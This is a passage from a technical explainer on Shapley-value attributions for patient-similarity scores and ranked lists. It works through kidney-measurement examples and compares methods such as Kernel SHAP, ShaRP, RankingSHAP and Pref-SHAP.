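| Case B | 2 × (3×2 − 2×2) = 4 | 2 × (−2×2 + 3×2) = 4 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 9 |

Creatinine differs from the query patient's value by two units in both cases, but its share is 8 in case A and 4 in case B. The shares differ because each includes half of the joint term, which is −8 for A and −16 for B.

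### Why a mismatch can have a negative share

Case A's urea is one unit above the query patient's. Adding urea before creatinine raises the squared distance by 3. Adding it after creatinine lowers the squared distance from 12 to 7, a change of −5. Urea's share of the squared distance is the average of these two changes, −1.

The fall comes from the correlation between the two variables. In this population, a patient whose creatinine is two units higher than another's has urea about 1.3 units higher on average, so one extra unit of urea brings the case closer to the usual pattern. The direction of the urea difference also matters. If case A's urea were one unit below the query patient's, the squared distance would be 23 and urea's share would be +7.

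The ages are identical and the urea values differ, but a clinician who sees "urea −1, age 0" may conclude that urea is the better match. If the program displays similarity instead of distance, the signs reverse and the mismatch in urea appears to count in the case's favour. Both displays are arithmetically correct, but they describe an average effect on the distance, and the clinician is likely to look for a judgement about how well two values agree.

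A positive share can also mislead, because a better match on that variable may not bring the case closer. In case B, urea's share is +4, but with identical urea the squared distance would rise from 9 to 13. Given the two-unit difference in creatinine, the difference in urea lowers the distance in both cases. Urea's share is positive in case B only because the average includes orders in which urea is added before creatinine and raises the squared distance by 12.

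These results also depend on how absent variables are handled. Here an absent urea value is set equal to the query patient's, so urea still affects the distance. A Mahalanobis distance that used creatinine alone would divide its squared difference, 4, by its variance, 0.6, and give 6.7 instead of 12. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser's way of filling in absent variables is equivalent to measuring the distance on the present variables alone only if the present and absent variables are uncorrelated, though they state the equivalence without this condition.

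Even taking the square root of the distance, which leaves the order of the cases unchanged, can change the sign of a variable's share. Urea's Shapley value is negative for case A's squared distance but +0.46 for the unsquared distance. For some of their charts, Mayrhofer and Filzmoser scale the shares of the squared distance down in proportion so that they add up to the unsquared distance. This would give urea −0.38 rather than +0.46.

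### Product kernels

Some similarity measures, called product kernels, multiply local similarities instead of adding them, so a single severe mismatch can bring the whole score close to 0. The most common example is the Gaussian kernel, in which each variable's factor is 1 when two patients have the same value and falls towards 0 as the difference between their values grows.

*Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025) gives an exact algorithm for these measures. It was designed for prediction models that add up a new patient's similarities to all the training patients, each multiplied by a coefficient. With one training patient and a coefficient of 1, the model's output is the similarity between two patients. An absent variable's factor is set to 1, so a coalition's payoff is the product of its members' factors.

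If two variables have local similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, the similarity score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With both variables absent, the score is 1.

| Variable | Change if it joins first | Change if it joins second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local similarity 0.9 | 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 | 0.09 − 0.1 = −0.01 | −0.055 |
| Local similarity 0.1 | 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 | 0.09 − 0.9 = −0.81 | −0.855 |

The shares add up to −0.91, the score minus that of a perfect match. If the second variable matched perfectly, the first would have a share of −0.1. The second variable's poor match shrinks that to −0.055, because the same factor lowers an already low score by less. So a variable with the same local similarity can have different shares in different cases. No factor in a Gaussian kernel exceeds 1, so no variable can have a positive share, and a mismatch can never raise the similarity, whereas it can with the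 quadratic distance.

With more variables, the general formula is

φⱼ = (zⱼ − 1) × Σ [ q! (n − q − 1)! / n! ] × e_q

where zⱼ is variable j's factor and the sum runs over q from 0 to n − 1. The quantity e_q is the total of all the products of q factors chosen from the other variables, and e₀ is 1. For the variable with factor 0.9, the formula gives (0.9 − 1) × (½ + ½ × 0.1) = −0.055, as in the table.

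The algorithm finds these totals without listing the coalitions. Multiplying out (1 + z₁t)(1 + z₂t)…(1 + zₙt) gives a polynomial in which the coefficient of t to the power q is the sum of all products of q different z values. To leave out variable j, the algorithm combines the polynomial for the variables before j with the one for the variables after it. Dividing the full polynomial by (1 + zⱼt) would be simpler, but similar methods that use division become numerically unstable at around 50 variables. In a timing test by Mohammadi and colleagues, listing every coalition handled at most 20 variables in 20 seconds, while their algorithm scaled to 1,000.

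They point out that their absence rule requires no data from other patients. The rule still implies a reference, because setting a factor to 1 in a Gaussian kernel has the same effect as giving the case the query patient's value. The attribution therefore explains how far the case falls short of a perfect match.

### Embeddings

When a neural network converts records into embeddings, there is usually no formula for attributing the similarity between two patients to variables. *An explanation method for Siamese neural networks* (Utkin, Kovalev and Kasimov, 2019) describes this difficulty for Siamese networks, which pass two inputs through identical networks and compare the embeddings. No inverse function maps a number in the embedding back to the inputs that produced it. Utkin and colleagues trained another network to reconstruct the inputs, which they acknowledge is a problem when data are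 scarce. The similarity game doesn't need an inverse function, because a program masks the original inputs, computes a new embedding and compares the scores.

Hamilton and colleagues found a formula for Shapley values in one special case, where each embedding is a plain average of features from different parts of the input and the score is the dot product of the two embeddings (the sum of the products of their matching entries). The score is then linear in the features of the masked item, so the result resembles the one for a weighted sum. Cosine similarity also divides by the lengths of the embeddings, which depend on every part of the input. The formula then no longer gives Shapley values, so Hamilton and colleagues use sampling instead.

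The variable contributions that Rigny and colleagues published for Great Ormond Street explain their random forest's long-stay predictions, but not why a particular child appeared in the list of similar patients. Explaining that would require masking parts of the child's record and rerunning the language model behind the embeddings for each coalition.

### Estimating the shares by sampling

Averaging over random orders is one way to estimate the shares. Lundberg and Lee proposed another, Kernel SHAP, which draws random coalitions and fits a linear regression to their payoffs. The regression predicts v(S) by adding a constant and one coefficient for each variable present. Each coalition has the weight

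(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With every coalition included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. With a sample, they are estimates.

Kernel SHAP forces the coefficients to add up to the difference between the full payoff and the empty one, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual estimates are accurate. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, noted that the original method gave no measure of uncertainty and no guidance on how many samples to draw. In 250 repeated runs on a prediction from census data, they found that nearly all the error was random variation from the choice of coalitions rather than systematic bias. They added confidence intervals and a way to detect when the estimates have settled.

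Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that Kernel SHAP's typical error shrinks at the same rate as the error from sampling random orders, so halving it takes four times as many evaluations. In case A of the kidney example, urea's marginal contribution is 3 or −5, depending on whether it comes before or after creatinine. With ten random orders, urea's estimated share has the wrong sign about 17% of the time.

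Pairing each sample with its opposite helps a great deal. For random orders, this means using each order together with its reverse. In the order creatinine, urea, age, the contributions for case A are 12, −5 and 0. In the reverse order they are 4, 3 and 0. The averages are 8, −1 and 0, exactly the Shapley values. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that one order and its reverse always give the exact answer when variables interact only in pairs, as they do in a quadratic distance. Kernel SHAP can pair each coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the other variables. According to *PolySHAP* (2026), this pairing gives the same estimates as a regression that also includes every pair of variables.

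*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why pairing works. Any payoff is the sum of an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which has the same size for both but opposite signs. In the even part, a variable's contribution in any order cancels its contribution in the reverse order, so only the odd part affects the Shapley value. Pairing removes the even part from the estimate. The paper's method, OddSHAP, fits only the odd part and includes interactions among three or more variables when they seem important.

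The choice of method matters in practice. In a test with 79 variables from the US health survey NHANES and about 5,900 evaluations, the mean squared error was 0.0035 for random orders and 0.000058 for OddSHAP, about 60 times smaller. Leverage SHAP, a modified Kernel SHAP that chooses coalition sizes evenly, had an error of 0.00062. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) introduced Leverage SHAP and reports that it halves Kernel SHAP's error on average. These figures come from prediction models, so the error for a patient similarity score may differ. At Great Ormond Street, the average score of the nearest case and that of the nearest ten differed by 0.004, so an error of 0.01 in one variable's share would exceed that gap.

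Masking both records need not double the computation. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) studies models that compare an image with a text. The two inputs go through separate networks, so 100 masked images and 100 masked texts require 200 embeddings but give 10,000 pairs to score. Because these pairs share embeddings, their scores are not independent and contain less information than scores from 10,000 independently masked pairs would. Reusing embeddings also reduces the computation for two patient records if the system embeds them separately.

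The choice of players also affects the error. Language models split text into short pieces, and Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026) found in *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* that one model had split the diagnosis "saddle embolus" into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". Masking only some of these pieces leaves meaningless text. For long captions of medical images, with over 70 players, 50,000 sampled masks appeared to be too few for a stable result. Grouping words into phrases reduced the number of players to fewer than 15 and improved the fit after adjustment for the number of terms, but the ungrouped version did slightly better on long captions in a test that added and removed the most important inputs.

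More samples cannot fix unrealistic inputs. When a program masks most of a record, the network has to embed an input unlike its training records, and the resulting score may have little to do with the original patient. These scores can strongly affect the Shapley value, which gives each very small coalition a large weight. Baniecki and colleagues therefore use weighted Banzhaf values, which can give more weight to coalitions that keep most of the inputs. These values need not satisfy the efficiency axiom, so the shares may not add up to the score.

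## From a similarity score to a rank: which payoff is being divided

The Shapley values calculated so far explain how far one case is from the query patient. A clinician looking at a ranked list is more likely to ask why case A is above case B. That question leaves open which number to divide among the variables and what to substitute for the absent ones, so it does not define a game. The designer must choose both, and a different choice can change a variable's share from positive to negative.

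Many systems explain the score even when their purpose is to rank. *Explainable Detection of Anomalous Unit Prices in Public Procurement* (2026) describes one that helps auditors find suspicious prices in public purchasing. The system gives each of 19 variables a Shapley value, and these values add up to the difference between an item's estimated risk and the average risk of a background sample. The auditor can see why an item's risk is high, but not why another item ranks above it.

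### Five payoffs for the same list

A ranked list offers at least five payoffs:

- Score: the similarity or distance of one case.
- Score difference: one case's score minus another's.
- Rank: the position of one case in the list, with 1 at the top.
- Presence in the top k: 1 if the case is among the first k, and 0 if it is not.
- Agreement of the whole order: how closely the order produced by a coalition matches the actual order. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of cases that two lists put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Identical lists score 1 and reversed lists score −1.

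The table shows how each payoff is divided among the three variables of the kidney example, for a list containing only cases A and B. As before, an absent variable takes the query patient's value. For the score difference and the whole order, the program replaces the values in both cases at once. For the other three payoffs, it changes only case B, so case A stays at a squared distance of 7.

| Payoff | Creatinine | Urea | Age | Total |
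|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B's squared distance | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Case B's squared distance minus case A's | −4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Case B's rank | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Case B's presence in the top one | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Kendall's tau with the actual order | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The total to be divided is the payoff with all variables present minus the payoff with none. For case B's rank, the total is 2 − 1 = 1, because the real case B ranks second and an altered case B that matched the query patient on every variable would rank first.

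All five rows satisfy the four axioms and use the same patients and distance formula, but creatinine's share is positive, negative or zero depending on the payoff.

The second and last rows differ even though they use the same altered cases. With only urea present, case A leads by 9. Adding creatinine cuts the score difference to 1, but case A is still first. Creatinine never changes which case comes first, so it is a null player for the order.

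The last row also depends on how ties are handled. With no variables present, or with creatinine alone, the two cases are equally distant from the query patient, and tau is set to 0 in the table. If the software broke ties by listing case A first, every coalition would produce the correct order and all three shares would be zero.

### Why a score can change while a rank does not

A case's rank is one more than the number of cases closer to the query patient, so a variable can change the rank only by moving the case past another one. In the example, age adds 1 to case B's squared distance whichever other variables are present. The increase is from 0 to 1, from 12 to 13 or from 8 to 9, and it never crosses case A's squared distance of 7. Age's share is therefore 1 for case B's squared distance and 0 for its rank.

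A rank attribution also depends on which other cases are in the list. Suppose the case base gains a third case that matches the query patient except for an age difference of 3.5, so its squared distance is 12.25. Adding age to creatinine or urea alone now raises case B's squared distance from 12 to 13, which moves it behind the new case. The shares of case B's rank change from 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to one third each, although case B is the same and still ranks second. If a hospital adds records every week, its explanations could change in this way.

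*ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with eight college applicants, each scored as 0.4 times grade point average (GPA) plus 0.4 times SAT result plus 0.2 times essay mark.

| Applicant | GPA | SAT | Essay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Cal | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Dia | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Eli | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Fay | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Kat | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.0 |
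| Leo | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| Osi | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Ranking the applicants by essay alone gives the same top four in the same order, although the essay has the lowest weight. This is because GPA and SAT add up to 9 for each of the first six applicants and contribute 3.6 points to each of their scores, so only the essay separates these applicants. If Dia's essay mark rose from 4 to 5, her score would rise from 4.4 to 4.6, but she would only draw level with Bob and Cal and stay third.

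The example is not entirely clear-cut, because Eli's fourth place depends on how the program breaks ties. On the essay alone, Eli is level with Fay, Leo and Osi. The SAT result alone could also produce the same four applicants, with Eli ahead of Dia. The example still shows that a variable's weight is a poor guide to its influence on the order. A heavily weighted variable cannot separate cases that all have the same value, and two heavily weighted variables can cancel each other out.

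To attribute an item's rank to its variables, ShaRP keeps the item's values for the variables in a coalition and draws the remaining values from other items in the dataset. It then finds where the altered item would rank among the real ones and averages that rank over the draws. Pliatsika and colleagues reverse the sign, so a positive share means a better rank.

They applied this to 189 US computer science departments, ranked by publication counts in four research areas. Texas A&M University was 34th. Interdisciplinary research contributed most to its score, followed by artificial intelligence and systems, while theory had a negative share. Systems contributed most to its rank (20.8 places), followed by artificial intelligence (19.5), interdisciplinary research (18.7) and theory (2.0). Together these shares put the university about 61 places above the middle of the list.

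Theory's share changes sign partly because the baselines differ. A few very high scores pull the average up, so more than 70% of departments are below it. An unremarkable publication count can therefore lower a department's score relative to the average and still improve its rank relative to the middle of the list.

Further down the list, where many departments have nearly equal scores, the contributions to the score become small and hard to tell apart, but the contributions to rank do not. Scores from the embeddings at Great Ormond Street are also very close, so a variable with a negligible share of the score could move a child's record several places.

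*CQD-SHAP* (2025) uses rank as the payoff, but its players are the parts of a query to a question-answering system rather than variables. The system can process each part with a neural network or with symbolic lookup. The Shapley values add up to the difference between an answer's rank when the network handles every part and its rank when the network handles none.

### Two attributions of case A's lead

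The gap of 2 between cases A and B can be divided in two ways. One way is to calculate an attribution for each case and subtract case A's from case B's. Case B's shares are 4 for creatinine, 4 for urea and 1 for age, and case A's are 8, −1 and 0, so the differences are −4, +5 and +1. A positive difference favours case A because it makes case B more distant than case A.

The other way is to start with case A and give it case B's values one variable at a time. The payoff is the resulting change in the squared distance from the query patient. Creatinine changes nothing, because the two cases have the same value. Raising case A's urea to case B's adds 1 in every coalition, and so does changing the age. The shares are therefore 0 for creatinine and 1 each for urea and age.

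Both attributions add up to 2. The payoffs show where they part:

| Variables present | Subtraction: B's distance minus A's | Swap: change in A's distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Creatinine | 0 | 0 |
| Urea | 9 | 1 |
| Age | 1 | 1 |
| Creatinine, urea | 1 | 1 |
| Creatinine, age | 1 | 1 |
| Urea, age | 10 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

The two games differ only when urea is present and creatinine is absent. In the subtraction game, an absent creatinine takes the query patient's value. A high urea value is unusual at that creatinine level, so it adds a lot to the distance. In the swap game, an absent creatinine keeps case A's value, which is two units above the query patient's and makes the high urea value less unusual.

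Each attribution satisfies every axiom for its own game. Creatinine is a null player in the swap game, so its share must be zero. It isn't a null player in the subtraction game, because adding it can reduce case A's lead from 9 to 1. The null-player axiom therefore doesn't require a variable's share to be zero just because two cases have the same value for it.

Subtraction compares both cases with a perfect match and shows how much more each mismatch with the query patient adds to case B's distance than to case A's. The creatinine mismatch adds less in case B because it occurs alongside a larger urea mismatch, but someone who read "creatinine −4" would probably conclude, wrongly, that case B matched better on creatinine. The swap compares the cases with each other and shows which differences between them account for the gap in distance. This is closer to what a clinician usually means by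 "why is A above B?"

The swap has a formula for quadratic distances, which follows from the dividends in the same way as the formula for a single case. If aₖ and bₖ are the differences of cases A and B from the query patient in variable k, then

φₖ = (bₖ − aₖ) × [Mₖ₁(a₁ + b₁) + … + Mₖₙ(aₙ + bₙ)]

For urea, this is (2 − 1) × (−2×4 + 3×3) = 1. The first factor makes a feature's share zero whenever the two cases have the same value for it. If the program starts with case B and inserts case A's values instead, the shares all change sign.

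A display that combines both kinds of attribution can look inconsistent. The shares of the loss from a perfect match to case A are 8, −1 and 0, and those from case A to case B are 0, 1 and 1. These add up to 8, 0 and 1, but the shares from a perfect match straight to case B are 4, 4 and 1. The total is 9 either way, but the swap's shares depend on the intermediate case. Subtraction avoids this problem because its shares for A against B and B against C always add up to its shares for A against C. This is a reason to use subtraction in a program that shows an attribution beside every case, although subtraction also gives shares to values that two cases have in common.

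Subtraction and swapping give the same result for weighted sums such as SupportPrim PT's, because each variable's share is the difference between its two terms. The results can differ only when variables interact.

### Methods that compare two items directly

Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, use swapping to explain predictions and call the results Pairwise Shapley values. They took the idea from property valuation, where an appraiser starts with the price of a comparable home and adjusts it for the differences. In one explanation of a predicted sale price in King County, Washington, having 430 fewer square feet than the comparable home lowered the prediction by $27,000, and having traffic noise two levels lower raised it by $38,000. The same method can be applied to patients, with case A in place of the comparable home, if the function to explain is distance from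 a fixed query patient.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on home prices, a property of polymers, and drugs that might inhibit HIV. In one home-price test, they changed only the floor area of 500 properties. Their method attributed the whole change in each prediction to floor area, while a method that drew absent values from similar homes spread some of it over other variables. This result follows from the axioms, because every variable with the same value before and after the change is a null player in the swap game. The test shows that the method works as defined, but not that people understand it better.

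Swapping is also fast, since it uses one reference instead of a whole population. An explanation took 0.08 seconds, compared with 1.83 seconds when absent values were drawn from all the training data. Software can save more time by leaving out the variables that have the same value in both items. If 20 of 29 variables match, 512 coalitions remain instead of about 537 million.

Xu and colleagues choose a reference that resembles the item they want to explain, partly to avoid unrealistic mixtures of the two. In a ranked list, the clinician's question determines which two cases are compared, so the reference can't be chosen for its similarity. If cases A and B are very different, swapping feature values between them may produce a patient who could hardly exist.

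ShaRP's pairwise method also swaps values, but it uses rank as the payoff. Pliatsika and colleagues used it to explain why Georgia Tech ranked fifth and Stanford sixth among computer science departments. Stanford had higher publication counts in three of the four areas, and Georgia Tech led only in systems, 7.8 to 5.4. Systems improved Georgia Tech's rank by about five places, which outweighed the other areas.

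They state that the shares add up to half the difference in rank, because their derivation uses the average of the two items' outcomes as its baseline. But their algorithm takes absent values only from the other item, so the steps from one item to the other add up to the whole difference, apart from the effect of ties.

Ties are hard to avoid. In the kidney example, giving case A either case B's urea or case B's age raises its squared distance to 8, still less than case B's 9, so neither change alone alters the order. Making both changes turns case A into a copy of case B, so its new rank depends on the rule for ties. If the rule puts the copy second, urea and age each get credit for half a place. If it puts the copy first, they get no credit.

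### When preferences form a cycle

Subtracting attributions assumes that each case has its own score. *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (Hu, Chau and colleagues, 2022) studies data for which this assumption fails. Its models learn from contests between two items and predict which will win. The simpler kind gives each item x a score f(x) and bases its prediction for x against y on f(x) − f(y). By additivity, the attribution for the contest is then x's attribution minus y's.

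A score f that gives each patient a single number cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The differences f(A) − f(B), f(B) − f(C) and f(C) − f(A) would all have to be positive, but they always add up to zero. Subtracting one patient's Shapley values from another's would then explain a score that gets at least one of these comparisons wrong.

Hu and colleagues instead model the preference directly, as a function g(x, y) of two items that changes sign when x and y are swapped. Their method, Pref-SHAP, treats each variable as one player and masks it in both items together. A coalition's payoff is the average preference given both items' values for the variables in the coalition.

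To test it, they created 1,000 items in three groups and simulated 40,000 contests. A different variable decided the contests between each pair of groups, and a fourth decided those within a group. The direct model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was 0.98, against 0.71 for the model that scored each item. Pref-SHAP, but not subtraction, identified the variable that decided contests between the first two groups.

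The gap was smaller on real data. On 60,000 Pokémon battles, the area under the curve was 0.86 for the direct model and 0.82 for the score model. Pref-SHAP also found that speed mattered as well as type in these battles. On 106 fights between male dwarf chameleons, the areas were 0.92 and 0.80. Part of the improvement in the explanations therefore comes from a better model rather than a better way of dividing credit.

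A similar-patient system that sorts cases by distance cannot produce a cycle, because each case has only one distance from the query patient. Subtraction is then arithmetically sound, and Pref-SHAP's payoff reduces to it. If absent variables took the query patient's values, Pref-SHAP would also give creatinine −4 in the comparison of cases A and B. Cycles could arise in a system that learned from clinicians' judgements about which of two cases matched better, if it compared cases directly instead of scoring each one.

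### Explaining the order of a whole list

A clinician may also want to know what determines the order of the whole list. *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) masks the same variables in every item, ranks the altered items, and uses Kendall's tau between the new and original orders as the payoff. Because this gives one number per coalition, ordinary SHAP software can calculate the shares.

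The RankingSHAP paper demonstrates its method on an artificial model for ranking job candidates. The model adds up scores for skills, experience and grades, and usually multiplies the total by 0.1 if the candidate does not meet the job's minimum requirements. When some candidates fall short, the requirements have a large effect on the order. In one test where all the candidates met the requirements, RankingSHAP gave the requirements a share close to zero, while averaging the attributions of the individual scores still ranked the requirements as the most important feature.

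In the Norwegian spine system, sex is a similar variable. The system retrieves only patients of the same sex as the query patient, so sex helps determine who is in the list but cannot affect their order. An explanation of the order would leave sex out, and a clinician might wrongly conclude that the system ignores it.

Heuss and colleagues also tested RankingSHAP on two public collections of search queries, one with 46 variables and one with 136. They compared each method's ranking of the variables with a reference ranking. For the three most important variables, RankingSHAP was off by an average of 0.1 places on the 46-variable collection and 0.7 on the 136-variable one. Averaged score attributions were off by 2.7 and 24.1 places. The reference ranking came from a more precise estimate of the same tau-based Shapley values that RankingSHAP estimates. The test therefore shows that RankingSHAP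 approximates those values well and that score attributions approximate them poorly, but it cannot show that tau is the right payoff.

Tau gives the same weight to a swap at the bottom of a list as to one at the top, although a clinician may read only the first few cases. Heuss and colleagues suggest counting only pairs that include one of the top k items. *RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) uses normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) as the payoff, which is designed to emphasise the top. NDCG gives each item points for its relevance, reduces them the further down the list the item appears, adds them up, and divides the sum by the total for the best possible order.

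For patients, someone would have to supply the relevance scores. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest using the ranking model's own scores when there are no human ratings. The payoff then measures how well a coalition keeps the cases with the highest similarity near the top, but not whether those cases are clinically useful.

They argue that a payoff should never fall when an item becomes more relevant, or when a more relevant item moves above a less relevant one. Several common measures meet both conditions, including the proportion of relevant items in the top k, so the conditions narrow the choice of payoff but do not settle it.

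Heuss and colleagues say that RankingSHAP inherits the Shapley axioms from SHAP, while Chowdhury and colleagues say that it violates all four of their ranking versions of the axioms. They disagree because they describe the method differently. Chowdhury and colleagues describe RankingSHAP as fitting a simple model and using tau to compare its orders with the original model's. Heuss and colleagues convert each coalition's order into a number and then apply the Shapley rule to those numbers. The axioms hold under that definition, as they do for any payoff.

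In tests on web passages and news articles, Chowdhury and colleagues rebuilt each list from its attributions and compared it with the original. For ten web passages ranked by the language model BERT, the tau between the rebuilt and original lists was 0.59 with RankSHAP, 0.45 with RankingSHAP and 0.12 with random attributions. With 100 passages, RankSHAP's tau fell to 0.39, so even the best of these explanations leaves much of a long list's order unexplained.

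Thirty people also used the attributions to put five passages in order. The average tau was 0.56 with RankSHAP and 0.52 with RankingSHAP, a difference of about 8%, although the paper's text reports a 19.1% improvement over the strongest competitor. Random attributions scored 0.23, which suggests that participants relied partly on their own knowledge of the topics.

### How hard exact answers are to compute

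The choice of payoff also determines whether an exact calculation is feasible. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (Standke, Tziavelis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how hard this calculation is for several ways of ranking the rows of a table. One of them, sorting rows by the sum of their entries, covers similarity measures that are weighted sums. Each row is a case, each column is a variable, and each entry is the number of points that the variable adds to the case's similarity score. For each coalition of variables, every case is scored on only the columns in that coalition.

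If the table's entries are integers of moderate size, an algorithm can compute exact Shapley values for a case's rank, or for the number of pairs in the wrong order, in time polynomial in the size of the table. Computing them for a case's presence in the top k, or for the largest distance any case moves in the list, is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the ways to satisfy a logical formula. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for that problem.

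Ranks are easier because they break down into pairs. A case's rank is one plus the number of other cases ahead of it, so by additivity the rank's attribution is the sum of the attributions for those pairwise orders. For each pair, the algorithm goes through the variables one by one and tracks the possible differences between the two totals. Many coalitions lead to the same difference, so the algorithm can treat them together. If SupportPrim PT's 29 variables all had weights of 8 or less and local similarities in tenths, there would be fewer than 5,000 possible differences to track. Presence in the top k doesn't break down this way, because it depends on how many other cases are ahead at the same time.

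These results don't cover quadratic distances or embeddings. With very large integers, attributing even the order of two cases becomes #P-hard. If the number of variables is fixed, exact attribution takes polynomial time for every payoff in the study. Random sampling also gives efficient estimates with a small absolute error for all of them. A payoff that suits the question can therefore still be used when its exact attributions are hard to compute.

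Standke and colleagues also give an example in which the choice of payoff changes the shares. Four rows have the entries (20, 26), (30, 13), (40, 0) and (0, 39), and both columns have a weight of 1. The players are the two weights, and an absent weight is 1 or 2 with equal probability. When the payoff is agreement with the original order, measured by the number of swapped pairs, each weight has a share of 3/4. When the payoff is the position of the fourth row, the first weight has a share of 3/8 and the second −9/8, where a negative share means a worse place. The fourth row comes first only when the first weight is 1 and the second is 2.

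Rank attributions take longer to compute than pairwise ones. Pliatsika and colleagues ranked 3,546 people in Alaska by a model's prediction of whether they earned more than $50,000, using ten variables. An exact explanation of one person's rank took about 1,957 seconds, because the program drew absent values from everyone else in the data. Comparing two people took 2.5 seconds. With only 20 reference people and stored results, the rank explanation took 9.45 seconds, and its shares still added up almost exactly to the correct rank. As with Kernel SHAP, though, the individual shares may be less accurate than the total.

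## Interactions between variables and what one number per variable hides

The Shapley value reduces whichever payoff a designer chooses to one number per variable. A game with 20 variables has more than a million coalition payoffs but only 20 shares, so very different games can produce the same shares, and the shares don't show how the variables interact.

Two variables interact if the effect of one on the payoff depends on whether the other is present. Correlation, by contrast, concerns which values tend to occur together in patients. A group's dividend is the amount it creates beyond what its subgroups create, and two variables interact when some group containing both has a nonzero dividend. A positive dividend for a pair means that the two variables contribute more together than separately, while a negative one means that their contributions overlap or cancel out. The Shapley value divides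 each dividend uniformly among the group's members, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) puts it, and adds these shares to what each variable contributes alone. Readers therefore cannot recover the individual shares from the totals.

### The same shares from different measures

Suppose the query patient has high blood levels of calcium and of parathyroid hormone, which regulates calcium. Two similarity measures each give a case 8 points for matching on both results. The additive measure gives 4 points for each match, while the joint measure gives 8 points if both results match and nothing otherwise.

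| | Additive measure | Joint measure |
|---|---|---|
| Only calcium matches | 4 | 0 |
| Only the hormone matches | 4 | 0 |
| Both match | 8 | 8 |
| Dividend of the pair | 0 | 8 |
| Shapley values | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| Points lost if one match fails | 4 | 8 |

The joint measure has a medical rationale. High calcium together with high parathyroid hormone suggests an overactive parathyroid gland, while either result alone has other common causes. If the laboratory later reports that the case's hormone result was wrong, the case keeps half its points under the additive measure but loses them all under the joint measure. A clinician who had read "calcium 4, hormone 4" would probably expect the case to lose 4 points under either measure.

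Variables can also affect a distance and still get no credit. Suppose a distance equals 3 times the squared difference in pulse pressure (systolic minus diastolic blood pressure), measured in units of 10 mmHg. A case whose systolic and diastolic pressures are both 10 mmHg above the query patient's has the same pulse pressure, so its distance is 0. If an absent variable takes the query patient's value, either pressure alone gives a distance of 3. The dividends are 3 for each variable and −6 for the pair, so each variable's share is 3 − 3 = 0.

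If a nurse corrected the case's systolic reading down by 10 mmHg, the distance would rise from 0 to 3. But a clinician who saw two zeros might wrongly conclude that the system ignores blood pressure or that the two patients' pressures match.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) works through a similar calculation for a model with two variables, x₁ and x₂. The payoff is 3/4 with neither present, 1 with x₁ alone, 5/4 with x₂ alone, and 1 with both. Adding x₁ raises the payoff by 1/4 if x₂ is absent and lowers it by 1/4 if x₂ is present. These changes average to 0, so x₁ gets a share of 0 and x₂ gets the whole increase of 1/4. Yet x₁ alone raises the payoff to 1, the same value as with both variables.

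A joint effect can also be divided unequally. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) compares three methods on the model x₁ + x₁x₂², with zero as the reference for both variables. Gradient × input multiplies each variable's value by the rate at which the output changes with it. Integrated gradients instead uses the average of that rate along a straight line from the reference to the actual values. With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the output is 15, of which 12 is joint.

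| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 15 | 24 | 39 |
| Integrated gradients | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Shapley value | 9 | 6 | 15 |

Integrated gradients gives x₂ two thirds of the joint effect because x₂ enters the formula squared. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally because its payoffs depend only on whether each variable is present or absent. The two methods also differ on which variable contributed more. They give the same results for squared distances, where every joint term is a plain product of two differences. Integrated gradients would therefore also give 8, −1 and 0 for case A in the kidney example. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) states that each of the main families of attribution methods can mask interactions, so switching methods does not avoid the problem.

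### The dispute over additivity

Critics often blame the additivity axiom, which requires each player's share in the sum of two games to equal the sum of its shares in the separate games. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the sum of two games has no especially clear meaning. They quote a textbook by the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

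The paper's main example is a model that multiplies its variables together. If the variables are independent and each averages zero, the average output is zero unless every variable is fixed at its actual value. Each variable therefore gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. With two variables at 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each variable gets 0.5.

Symmetry and efficiency are enough to force this equal split without additivity, because the whole output is a single dividend. Additivity matters when a game has several dividends, because it requires each variable's share to be the sum of its shares of the separate dividends.

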